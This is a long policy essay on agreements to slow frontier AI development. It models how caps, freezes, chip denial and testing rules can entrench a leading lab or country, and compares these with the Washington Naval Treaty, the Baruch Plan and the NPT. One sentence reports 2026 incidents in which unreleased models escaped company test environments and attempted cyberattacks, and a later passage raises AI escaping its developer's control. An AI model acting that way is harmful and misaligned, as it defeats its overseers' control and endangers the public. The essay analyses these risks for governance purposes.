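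Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all the laboratories would fail, since each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because the firms in their model can watch each other and respond at any time. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one level of research for the whole period, so none can reward a rival for holding back or punish it for not doing so. Real laboratories fall somewhere between these cases, because they notice each other's releases and adjust, but learn about rivals' internal models late.

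In theory, full publication would have the same effect as a common rule. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings on capability, none could get ahead, so none would have an incentive to race. Each would also bear the full risk of its own research, because that research would advance the whole field. But any delay in publishing would restore part of the head start, and keeping research private would restore more. The findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

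Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could make development safer by leading laboratories to devote more computing power to safety. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the laboratories would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The same safety share under a common rule would reduce the risk to 4%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

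A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large gain for an agreement without penalties, but the accord does not guarantee that safety spending would rise fivefold. Gan does not model how well the audits would work. The audits could also help if they showed each laboratory what its rivals were building, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to know in order to pace. But the accord does not require anyone to publish the results.

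## How an agreement can preserve or widen the leader's advantage

Unlike the White House Accord, an agreement that limits capability or speed also affects who stays ahead, and the size of the effect depends on the terms. Suppose a single number describes each side's capability. The leader starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year, while the follower starts at 80 and gains 14. Without an agreement, the follower closes the gap by 4 points a year and catches up after five years, when both stand at 150. The table shows where each side would stand after five years under different terms.

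| Terms | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pact** | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| **Both freeze** | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| **Both gain at most 5 a year** | 125 | 105 | 20 |
| **The same cap, and the leader denies the follower chips** | 125 | 95 | 30 |
| **Only the leader pauses** | 100 | 150 | Follower 50 ahead |

The fourth row assumes that the follower can gain only 3 points a year without the chips. In the last row, the follower reaches parity after about 1.4 years, the time it needs to cover 20 points at 14 a year. Real capability does not fit on one scale, and growth is never this steady, but the example makes it easier to compare terms that may all sound fair.

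### Freezes and equal speed limits

Under a freeze that applies equally to both sides, the leader gives up 10 points a year but no longer has to worry about being overtaken, while the follower gives up 14 points a year and the parity it would have reached in year 5.

If the danger comes from the most capable system, safety clearly requires the leader to stop, but it is less clear that the follower must stop too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more capable firm's progress creates risk, so a follower that moves from 80 to 100 adds none. They also assume that a system already above the safety threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety research catches up with it, so a freeze does not remove the danger at once.

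There are other safety reasons to hold the follower back. A second developer at 100 gives thieves another target, and it may be less careful than the first. If the pact collapses, a race between equals may be more dangerous than a race with a clear leader. A freeze is also easier to check than a rule that lets one side continue, because under a freeze any large training run is a violation.

An equal speed limit is milder than a freeze. Fortune (2026) reports that employees of frontier AI companies have asked in an open letter for a slowdown that holds every company to the same rules at the same time. Simultaneous limits ease companies' reluctance to slow down first. In the example, however, an equal cap of 5 points a year keeps the gap at 20, just as a freeze does.

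The cap also makes the follower wait longer to reach any given level of capability. The follower would reach the leader's present level of 100 in 1.4 years without a pact, but in four years under the cap. Until then, only the leader can sell products at that level or put them to military use. A limit that allows equal percentage growth is worse for the follower. At 5% a year, the leader would reach about 128 in five years and the follower 102, so the gap would grow to between 25 and 26 points.

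Which activities an agreement limits matters as much as how strict the limit is. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that laboratories use for research, with no cap on deployment. It estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China used half of its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left over as China to run AI in its economy and armed forces. The agreement would therefore equalize computing power for research but widen the American lead in deployment.

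Parrack, who writes from an American national security perspective, regards this as a reason to accept pacing. The United States could even use twice as much computing power for research as China does, extend its lead, and use the rest for safety and security. The lead would grow more slowly than the two-to-one ratio suggests, because research is hard to divide among more machines. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relation holds at smaller ratios, twice the computing power would make it about 1.4 times as fast.

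In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly assures readers that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That assurance may persuade the US government to slow down, but it gives the Chinese government a reason to refuse to take part.

### Limits that stop at release

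If an agreement covers only the models that companies release, the leader can comply with it while continuing to develop internal models at full speed. Suppose the cap of 5 points a year applies only to released models. After five years, the leader's best released model is at 125, but its best internal model is at 150.

The effect on the follower depends on how it was catching up. If its own research produced the 14 points a year, it too can continue in private, and both sides reach 150 as they would have without a pact. But followers learn a good deal from what leaders release, for example through distillation. If the follower relied entirely on those releases and now gains only 5 points a year, it reaches 105 while the leader reaches 150. Public comparisons would show a gap of 20 points when the real gap was 45.

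Even when a pact covers internal models, slow disclosure can still widen the lead, though by less than if the pact left them out. If a year passes before rivals see a new capability, a leader that gains 10 points instead of 5 adds 5 points to its lead before the follower can respond.

There are several safety reasons for an agreement to cover internal models and none for exempting them. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) recounts that the calls for a slowdown in 2026 followed incidents in which unreleased models escaped from test environments inside the companies and attempted cyberattacks. A model can also speed up AI research without being released. Limits on release mainly protect the public against misuse of the product.

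Rules on the internal use of models can be written so that they restrict the leader. Anthropic has promised not to use a new model for research on better AI for 14 days after training it. The promise, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers only models that advance the frontier. If a law imposed the same rule on every developer, it would not apply to a follower still behind the frontier.

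However, the wait would set the leader back only slightly and would do little for safety. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In it, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by just 37 days, because researchers kept working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

### Who writes the tests

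Under an agreement based on testing, someone has to design the tests, choose the inspectors and define what counts as dangerous. The leader is an obvious candidate because it knows the most about the most capable systems. If it takes on this role, its practices will probably comply already, while followers will have to change theirs. Compliance costs can also keep out new firms.

The speed limit can be the same for both sides and still favour the leader. Suppose each side may gain 5 points a year, but unfamiliar tests and slow approvals reduce the follower's progress by a fifth, to 4 points a year. Over five years, a 20-point gap grows to 25, although neither side has broken a rule.

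In a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Li Yuhua (2026) writes that if a joint slowdown relies on model testing, monitoring of computing power and third-party verification, American industry standards could become the template for international rules and restrict China's room to catch up. Li also suspects Anthropic of wanting to turn its skill in safety into an industry standard and profit as a referee. In the United States, Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

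A standard may be good even if its author profits from it, and there is some evidence against the view that Amodei's plan favors the leader. The plan's first step is to give outside evaluators ongoing access to a company, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, so the leader is exposing its own work first. But METR, the evaluator Amodei gives as an example, is American, and a Chinese company might not want to give it that access.

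Safety requires competent tests and inspectors with enough access to apply them, but the inspectors need not be appointed by the leader or the leader's government. However, people who have never worked with the most capable systems may not know how those systems fail, so some reliance on the leader's expertise is hard to avoid. The Toda Peace Institute, which agrees with Amodei about the scale of the risk, would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition.

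### Denying chips and other inputs

Denying the follower chips under an equal cap has a larger effect than the cap alone. The cap prevents the faster growth that would have brought the follower to parity, and the lack of chips then limits it to 3 of the 5 points a year that the cap allows. The gap grows from 20 to 30 points even though both sides obey the agreement.

Some American proposals similarly combine restraint with denying technology to a rival. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says the task for the United States and its allies is largely to decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Anthropic also wants democracies to shape the rules and norms for AI.

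The safety case for denial is strongest against a state that stays outside the agreement. If the members gained 5 points a year and an outsider gained 14, the outsider would close a 20-point gap in 2.2 years and could then race ahead alone. If the members could not slow it down, they might never agree to restrain themselves.

Denial can also be a penalty that ends when the other side signs. Goldstein and Salib think China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Such a threat helps safety if it produces an agreement the follower can accept, but it entrenches the leader if the restrictions continue whatever the follower does.

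Once the follower has signed and inspectors can check its work, the main remaining safety argument for limiting its chips is that extra chips would let it break out of the agreement faster if it cheated. That concern is real, but it also applies to the leader, which has more chips than anyone.

### Access in exchange for obedience

A leader can offer rewards as well as penalties. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies share the benefits of powerful AI with a widening group of countries in exchange for their support for its strategy. A follower that accepts such an offer gets useful technology without paying for all the research, but it may lose its own ability to develop the technology.

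Suppose the leader pays the follower to stop at 80 and continues to gain 10 points a year. After five years the gap is 70 points. If the follower then resumed at its old speed of 14 points a year, it would need 17.5 years to catch up, compared with five when the agreement began. Each year the leader has less to fear from the follower, and so less reason to keep paying.

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that a follower will foresee this and turn the offer down. A single large payment does not work either, because the follower could take the money and keep racing. They propose that the leader share knowledge instead. The follower gives up one kind of technology and receives the leader's discoveries in others, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Because the follower's knowledge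 keeps growing, it can still threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. But Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal, and one that is nearly level would presumably rather race.

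The terms of sharing also determine the size of the gap. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. In the example, a leader that gains 10 points a year and shares everything more than two years old keeps the follower 20 points behind. With a one-year delay, the gap is 10 points.

Sharing benefits on a condition such as "no secret training runs" rewards the follower for safety. Safety does not require the follower to buy the leader's products or support its foreign policy. It also does not require that the leader be able to cut off the benefits at will, and a follower that has closed its own laboratories has little protection against losing them.

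### When a freeze protects the follower

All of this assumes that the follower is catching up. Suppose instead that the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower 10, the reverse of the earlier rates. Without a pact, the leader reaches 170 in five years and the follower 130, so the gap doubles to 40. The next table shows how much each agreement changes the year 5 gap compared with no pact.

| Terms | Follower was catching up | Follower was falling behind |
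|---|---|---|
| **Freeze, or equal cap of 5** | 20 points wider | 20 points narrower |
| **Cap of 5, and the leader denies chips** | 30 points wider | 10 points narrower |

The freeze takes away one follower's chance of reaching parity, but it keeps the other from falling further behind. Whether an agreement entrenches the leader therefore depends on what would have happened without it. A constant or growing gap does not by itself show entrenchment. In the second column, even the cap with denial leaves the follower better off than no agreement, though 10 points worse off than an equal cap alone.

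Evidence on the United States and China supports both versions of the example. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) described Chinese models as catching up, even though it put America's share of computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%. Two months later CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the gap should widen if technical trends continued and chip controls proved effective. The more recent reports that China is falling further behind fit CNAS's view, but they cover only a short period.

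In CNAS's account, China falls behind partly because the United States is denying it chips. China could object that a freeze seems to protect it from falling further behind only because the United States created that danger. Whether to count existing chip controls when comparing a freeze with no agreement depends on whether they would continue if negotiations failed.

Expectations also affect who will sign. A follower that expects to fall further behind could welcome a freeze as much as a leader that expects to be overtaken. If each side expects to gain on the other, at least one of them must be wrong, but both will reject a freeze because each thinks its relative position would be better without one.

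### Bargaining over which agreement

In a stag hunt, the same outcome is best for both sides, and the difficulty is trusting each other to cooperate. But two sides may prefer any of several agreements to a race and still disagree about which to choose, like two friends who want to meet but prefer different coffee shops. A freeze suits the leader, while the follower would rather have a common ceiling.

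The political scientist Stephen Krasner described this kind of conflict in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He found that in broadcasting, telecommunications, radio frequency allocation and satellite remote sensing, states argued mainly about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Their relative power explained the result. Where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles, as in broadcasting and remote sensing, they created no common regime. They did create one where no state could settle the matter alone, as with radio frequencies, since a frequency is useless if everyone transmits on it. The rules then changed as power shifted.

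Krasner listed three ways a strong state can use power in a conflict over the terms of an agreement: it can decide who takes part, set the rules, or change what the others stand to gain and lose. An AI leader that appoints the inspectors is setting the rules, and one that denies chips or offers access is changing the others' gains and losses. On this view, a follower gets better terms only if the leader needs its cooperation.

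*Ruling the World* (Gruber, 2000) explains why a state might join an arrangement that leaves it worse off than before. The states that benefit may have "go-it-alone power", meaning they would gain from proceeding even if the others stayed out. Once they proceed, the old status quo is no longer an option, and the others join because being excluded would be worse than joining. Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In his account, Mexico sought a trade agreement after the United States and Canada had already made one, which made staying out more damaging.

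The leader in the example could do the same. It offers an equal cap when the gap is 20, and adds that if the follower refuses, it will continue at 10 points a year and restrict chips so that the follower gains only 6. The gap would then be 40 after five years. The follower would have preferred to continue towards parity, but that is no longer possible, so it signs. Its signature shows only that it prefers the agreement to the threatened outcome. A fair comparison should therefore leave out restrictions that the leader threatens in order to get a signature.

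Gruber's argument is weaker if going alone is dangerous. A leader that fears losing control of its AI gains little by racing on without the follower, and it also needs the follower to stop. The follower's bargaining position therefore improves the more firmly the leader believes its own warnings.

G. John Ikenberry gives a more favourable account of leaders in *After Victory* (2001), a study of how the winners of major wars built international order. He argues that a leader has reason to accept limits on its own conduct in return for weaker states' consent, because ruling by force is expensive and the leader's power may decline. Institutions give weaker states a voice and some assurance that the leader will neither dominate nor abandon them. After 1945, for example, the United States bound itself to its allies through NATO and to its economic partners through shared institutions.

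In Ikenberry's account, leading states accept restraint partly to preserve their advantage, by locking in a favourable order that may outlast the peak of their power. An AI agreement of this kind could entrench the leader and still be a good bargain for the follower, provided the leader's own laboratories faced inspection and limits that it could not easily escape. The bargain holds only while the leader needs its partners or the institutions can restrain it, and a decisive strategic advantage could remove both conditions. The American settlement after 1945 won over allies and former enemies, but the Soviet Union, the main rival, stayed outside most of it.

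China has so far shown little sign of agreeing to these terms. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts say that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column, recounts a conversation in Beijing in which a Chinese participant said of US-Soviet nuclear coordination, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Experts chosen by a newspaper and one unnamed official or scholar are thin evidence of government policy, but the suspicion is easy to understand because a freeze would keep the leader ahead.

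### A test for entrenchment

Almost any limit on a follower that is catching up preserves some of the leader's advantage. A term preserves more of it than safety requires if another term would be at least as safe and leave a smaller gap. Applying this test means estimating the gap with and without the agreement, then finding the alternative that is at least as safe and leaves the smallest gap. The advantage the leader would keep under that alternative is necessary for safety, and any further advantage is entrenchment.

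The cap of 5 points a year, combined with denial of chips, leaves a gap of 30 points where there would otherwise have been none. If the danger depends only on the most capable system, none of that gap is necessary for safety. If the leader supplied chips, the gap would be 20, but the most capable system would still be at 125 in year 5, so the world would be just as safe. The agreement could also let the follower gain 14 points a year until it drew level, after 2.2 years, and apply the cap to both from then on. The most capable system would again be at 125 in year 5, with no gap.

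The answer changes if the danger comes from speed. Perhaps any developer that gains more than 5 points a year is moving too fast for its own safety work to keep up, even if another company has already reached the same level. In that case the equal cap is necessary for safety, and it accounts for 20 of the 30 points. The other 10 come from denying chips to the follower, which might also be justified if the chips would let it break out of the agreement before anyone could respond.

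The test works best when applied to one term at a time. When the follower was falling behind, the cap with denial narrowed the gap compared with no agreement, so the agreement as a whole did not entrench the leader. But denial left the gap 10 points wider than it would have been without that term, which was unnecessary unless there was a separate safety reason for denial.

A quicker check is to swap the parties' names and ask whether the leader would still sign. This exposes a rule that restricts one named country, but it can miss a freeze, because a freeze's wording treats everyone alike. A leader at 100 may also say sincerely that it would accept being frozen at 80, because it will never have to do so.

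The full test requires knowing where the danger comes from. The leader usually has the best evidence about that but also the most to gain from a particular answer, so its reaction to a substitute term can reveal more than its stated reasons. If inspectors and safety researchers agree that another term is equally safe, and the leader rejects it only because the follower would catch up, the leader is protecting its lead.

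## What arms control treaties did for the powers that were ahead

Leading powers had to choose between such terms for battleships in 1922 and for nuclear weapons in 1946 and 1968. The naval agreement lasted 14 years, the 1946 plan never took effect, and the 1968 treaty still binds nearly every country. The useful questions in each case are who was ahead, what the terms fixed, who objected and how the leader's advantage changed.

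### The Washington Naval Treaty

At the end of the First World War, Britain still had the largest navy, but the United States had the money and the shipyards to overtake it. Japan trailed both. According to Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty*, when talks began in Washington in November 1921, Japan had 55% as many capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) as the United States, and its GDP was 18% of America's.

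The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the talks by proposing that everyone stop building capital ships and scrap many that they already had. The American share of the sacrifice was 13 ships under construction and two already launched, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Three months later the powers signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), with these limits in tons:

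| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Britain** | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| **Japan** | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| **France and Italy, each** | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. The three powers could build new capital ships only to replace old ones. They also promised not to add to their fortifications and naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. Britain's promise applied only east of 110° east, so it could still fortify Singapore.

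Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. Its planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be 1.5 times the size of the defending one. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, too small to attack with confidence, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times the size. The freeze on bases made up for some of the difference, because an American fleet that crossed the Pacific would find no strong base at the other end. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, American negotiators also had the help of code-breakers, who were reading Tokyo's cables and could confirm what it would take to get Japan to accept 60%.

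Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, thought the treaty was a good deal for Japan. He told colleagues that because Japan was so much weaker than the United States and Britain, "it will be to our advantage to keep them tied down". Costlow (2022) quotes the remark in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* and adds that most historians think Japan gained the most from the conference. The economic figures support Katō's view that the treaty protected Japan, the follower. If Japan and the United States had kept spending the same share of their income on warships, Japan's fleet would in time have fallen towards 18% of the American one.

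It is less certain that the Americans would have paid for such a race. President Harding planned to tell the others, if they refused his terms, "God damn you, it's a race!" This is the go-it-alone threat that Gruber describes. It worked on the admirals in Tokyo, who advised Katō that Japan could not compete with the United States in numbers. But many in Congress wanted to cut naval spending whatever the other powers did. A few years later Congress authorised eight large cruisers but funded only two.

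Admirals in all three countries felt that their governments had given too much away. Some retired American officers protested that without fortified bases the navy could neither protect the Philippines nor defeat Japan. The most consequential opponent was Katō Kanji, the Japanese delegation's chief naval aide. On the day Japan accepted 60%, he shouted that war with America had begun, and he spent the following years building a faction against the treaty. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how that opposition grew out of public view during a seemingly tranquil decade.

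Competition meanwhile moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. These included cruisers, which it held to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns. Costlow cites Asada's finding that Japan took the world lead in designing heavy cruisers, which its navy meant to use as substitutes for battleships. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for smaller warships. Another in London in 1930 allowed Japan tonnage equal to almost 70% of America's in those classes, though little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States softened the terms by agreeing to finish its own cruisers late, so that Japan's ratio would be 72% in 1935 and decline afterwards. Prime Minister Hamaguchi got the treaty approved over the navy's resistance. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of the wound.

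Japan then asked for a "common upper limit" for the three largest navies, the kind of equal cap that suits a follower. The United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would withdraw, its delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936, and the limits expired that December.

The battleship gap stayed close to what the treaty had set. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* estimates that in the early 1930s the United States had two-thirds more battleships than Japan, exactly the 5:3 ratio. Japan gained ground across the whole fleet, however, because American building fell behind Japanese building until the late 1930s. When the United States began to rearm in earnest, Japan faced the kind of rapid shift in power that Powell describes. A Japanese government paper warned in September 1941 that the American navy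 would outgrow Japan's after the following autumn, and Japan attacked that December.

Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is sceptical of arms control, holds the treaty partly responsible for that opening. This argument is in tension with another of his lessons, that the treaty mostly ratified cuts governments had already decided to make. Congress also built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, so the limits were not holding it back. Costlow answers that the prospect of further treaties made Congress reluctant to pay for ships it might soon have to scrap. That is plausible, but this motive is hard to distinguish from an ordinary wish to save money.

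The ratio was generous to Japan on economic grounds, but it still caused lasting resentment, partly because it put Japan's lower rank into a public document. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, years of bargaining had turned navies into measures of status as well as safety by 1936. Yet Japan's civilian leaders accepted the lower number twice. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, considers it rational for the navy to oppose limits that it thought endangered the country, and blames the withdrawal on a political system that let the navy's view prevail.

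### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the wartime research, had estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States therefore expected a rival to catch up, which gave it a reason to want an agreement soon.

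Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium and thorium in the ground. It would license and inspect all other nuclear activities, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Once the system was working and punishments for violations were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones, and give the Authority its knowledge of how to make them. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

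If every stage had gone ahead, the plan would have ended the American monopoly, and few leading powers have offered as much. But the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and hand over control of its uranium while the United States still had its bombs and was free to make more. The plan gave no dates for the stages, and Baruch made the American part "subject of course to our constitutional processes", so the US Senate might have refused to go through with it. If the process had stopped halfway, the Soviet Union would have given up its programme while the United States kept its weapons. Even after the final stage, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb, and nobody else could lawfully have learned.

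The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. That would have removed the American lead at the start, before any system existed to catch a country that built bombs in secret. Like the American plan, it put the greater risk on the other government. Baruch had already dismissed a bare ban, saying nobody would have faith in it.

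Moscow also objected to losing the veto. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which takes the Soviet side, points out that the Authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States could count on the majority. The commission's vote supports this. On 30 December 1946 it adopted a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to Kihss (1946) in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Baruch had a serious reason for removing the veto, since he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for long debate. But the rule would not have bound both sides equally, because no majority could have forced the United States to do anything while it alone had bombs.

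The plan went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the talks produced nothing. After refusing terms that would have stopped it, the Soviet Union raced to close the gap and tested its own bomb in August 1949, about when Bush and Conant had expected.

By the test for entrenchment, Baruch's plan preserved more of the American advantage than safety required. The United States could have offered, for example, to stop making new bombs on the day inspectors entered both countries, while keeping its existing ones as insurance until the system was working. That would have been about as safe for everyone and less one-sided, but it might not have saved the talks. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without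 necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The plan's failure is therefore poor evidence that fairer terms would have succeeded, but it does show how easily a reluctant follower can find grounds to refuse when the order of steps favours the leader.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only those five had done. These states promised not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promised not to acquire them and to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear plants.

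Two articles set out what the states without nuclear weapons would get in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to share the technology. Article VI commits every member to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it has no deadline, inspectors or penalty. The treaty took effect in 1970. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and by 2000 it had 187 members, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000). The indefinite extension reduced the bargaining power of the states without nuclear weapons, which could otherwise have made each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

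India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign. It called the treaty discriminatory because the treaty stopped new countries from acquiring weapons but let existing arsenals grow, and because only the countries without weapons had to accept inspection. The cut-off date, for example, allowed China to become a recognised nuclear power because it had tested its first bomb in 1964, but excluded India, which tested a device in 1974.

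Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain how such an unequal treaty could last. Scholars had usually described it either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else or as a grand bargain that most countries accepted willingly. Coe and Vaynman use a game-theoretic model to argue that it had to be both. Some countries wanted the bomb whatever others did, so the superpowers had to coerce them. But coercion takes a lot of resources, and the superpowers could sustain it only because most countries complied by choice.

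The two rivals also had to act together. If only one had punished a country for seeking the bomb, the other could have gained an ally by protecting that country. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation "collusion" because the superpowers agreed to it in private, sometimes disguised it, and pursued it at the expense of certain states. In their account, the superpowers could have colluded in the 1950s but still saw advantages in helping selected clients. They changed their minds after France and China acquired nuclear weapons and became harder to manage as allies.

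The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Labrosse's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts that trouble with allies was the main reason the superpowers cooperated. He thinks they did so because the Soviet Union was reaching parity and each could now destroy the other, which made both want stability in Europe and above all a West Germany without nuclear weapons. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said as much at the time, adding that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested a bomb in 1974, West Germany had already signed the treaty, and Moscow declined to criticise India. Nuti also notes that both superpowers ignored it when a useful partner sought the bomb. This weakens the case that they acted as a consistent cartel. But on either account, two rivals that had become roughly equal worked together to keep others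 from joining them, and an American-Chinese agreement on AI could have the same effect on every other country.

Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons. Besides the five, these are Israel, which probably had the bomb before the treaty opened for signature, and India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea joined the treaty and later left it. South Africa built a handful of bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the nuclear weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. More than 30 countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, and diplomats in the 1960s expected many more states to acquire them than did.

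Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of weapons, which earlier studies had not found. It is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty, because bombs are expensive and many of the countries best able to build them were allies that relied on American protection.

So far this looks like successful entrenchment, but the countries without weapons also gained something. Kaplow (2014) describes the core of many agreements as a bargain in which each state gives something up because the others do too. For most countries, their neighbours' restraint mattered most. A country that didn't acquire nuclear weapons ranked permanently below the five, but it remained level with regional rivals and avoided an arms race with them. Coe and Vaynman's theory depends on this, since a country will hold back willingly only if it expects the great powers to restrain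 its peers as well. Dalton (2026) examines what would happen if the United States and its friends abandoned the system, and calls the hope that nuclear weapons would solve their security problems "wishful thinking".

The treaty made the gap between the five and everyone else legal as well as military. It set no limits on the five's own arsenals, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. The stock has since fallen by more than four-fifths, mainly through American and Russian reductions, but none of the five has disarmed. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, warns of a three-way arms race between the United States, Russia and China that could push countries that now forgo nuclear weapons to seek their own.

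A good part of the five powers' advantage may have been necessary to avoid the danger of a world with dozens of nuclear states. Their exemption from inspection was unnecessary, because inspectors could have visited civilian reactors in all member states without making anyone less safe. Some nuclear powers later opened plants to inspectors voluntarily.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments owned the battleships and the bombs, whereas private companies own most frontier AI. The naval treaty did restrict private industry, by barring shipyards in the five countries from building oversized warships for anyone else, but this was fairly easy to enforce because only navies bought battleships. AI companies have millions of customers for the models that a treaty would restrict. The leading company also has to defend its lead against domestic as well as foreign rivals, and it can lobby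 its own government over the terms.

AI also changes much faster than the weapons in these treaties. Tonnage and gun size were still reasonable measures of a battleship in 1936, even though aircraft were making battleships less important. A limit on computing power, however, would allow more capability every year as algorithms improved. Hughes's proposal took about 90 days to become a treaty, which is almost half the average gap between American and Chinese models. If the parties announced a future start date for a freeze, each would have reason to rush before it. The NPT could use a past date because the whole world notices a nuclear explosion, whereas a laboratory can reach a new level of AI without anyone outside knowing.

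Software is also easy to copy. Unlike a navy that scraps a battleship, a developer that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have a copy elsewhere, and a thief can take a copy without removing the original. Baruch called control of raw materials a "keystone" of his plan, and the experts whose work he drew on thought it almost impossible to hide every step from uranium mine to finished bomb, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The chips that run AI models are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they have many legitimate uses.

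AI differs from these weapons most in where the danger comes from. A battleship threatens its owner's enemies, and a nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly if a government decides to use it. An advanced AI system might escape its developer's control, even if the developer is careful and means no harm. An AI treaty that copied the NPT, with a few recognised developers and a ban for the rest, would exempt the laboratories whose systems are most likely to cause a disaster. But the same danger could make a leader's promise of restraint more believable than Article VI. The nuclear powers could put off disarmament for decades because their stored warheads posed little threat to them, whereas a leader that fears its own AI would find it harder to wait.

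## The 2026 proposals to slow down among AI companies

Governments negotiated the naval and nuclear treaties, but the main American proposals for slowing AI in 2026 came from the companies that build it. In July, employees of these companies asked the government to help develop ways to slow down. By the end of November, the head of a leading company wanted a law that would let an agency stop a laboratory from training a model.

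### From a staff statement to a draft law

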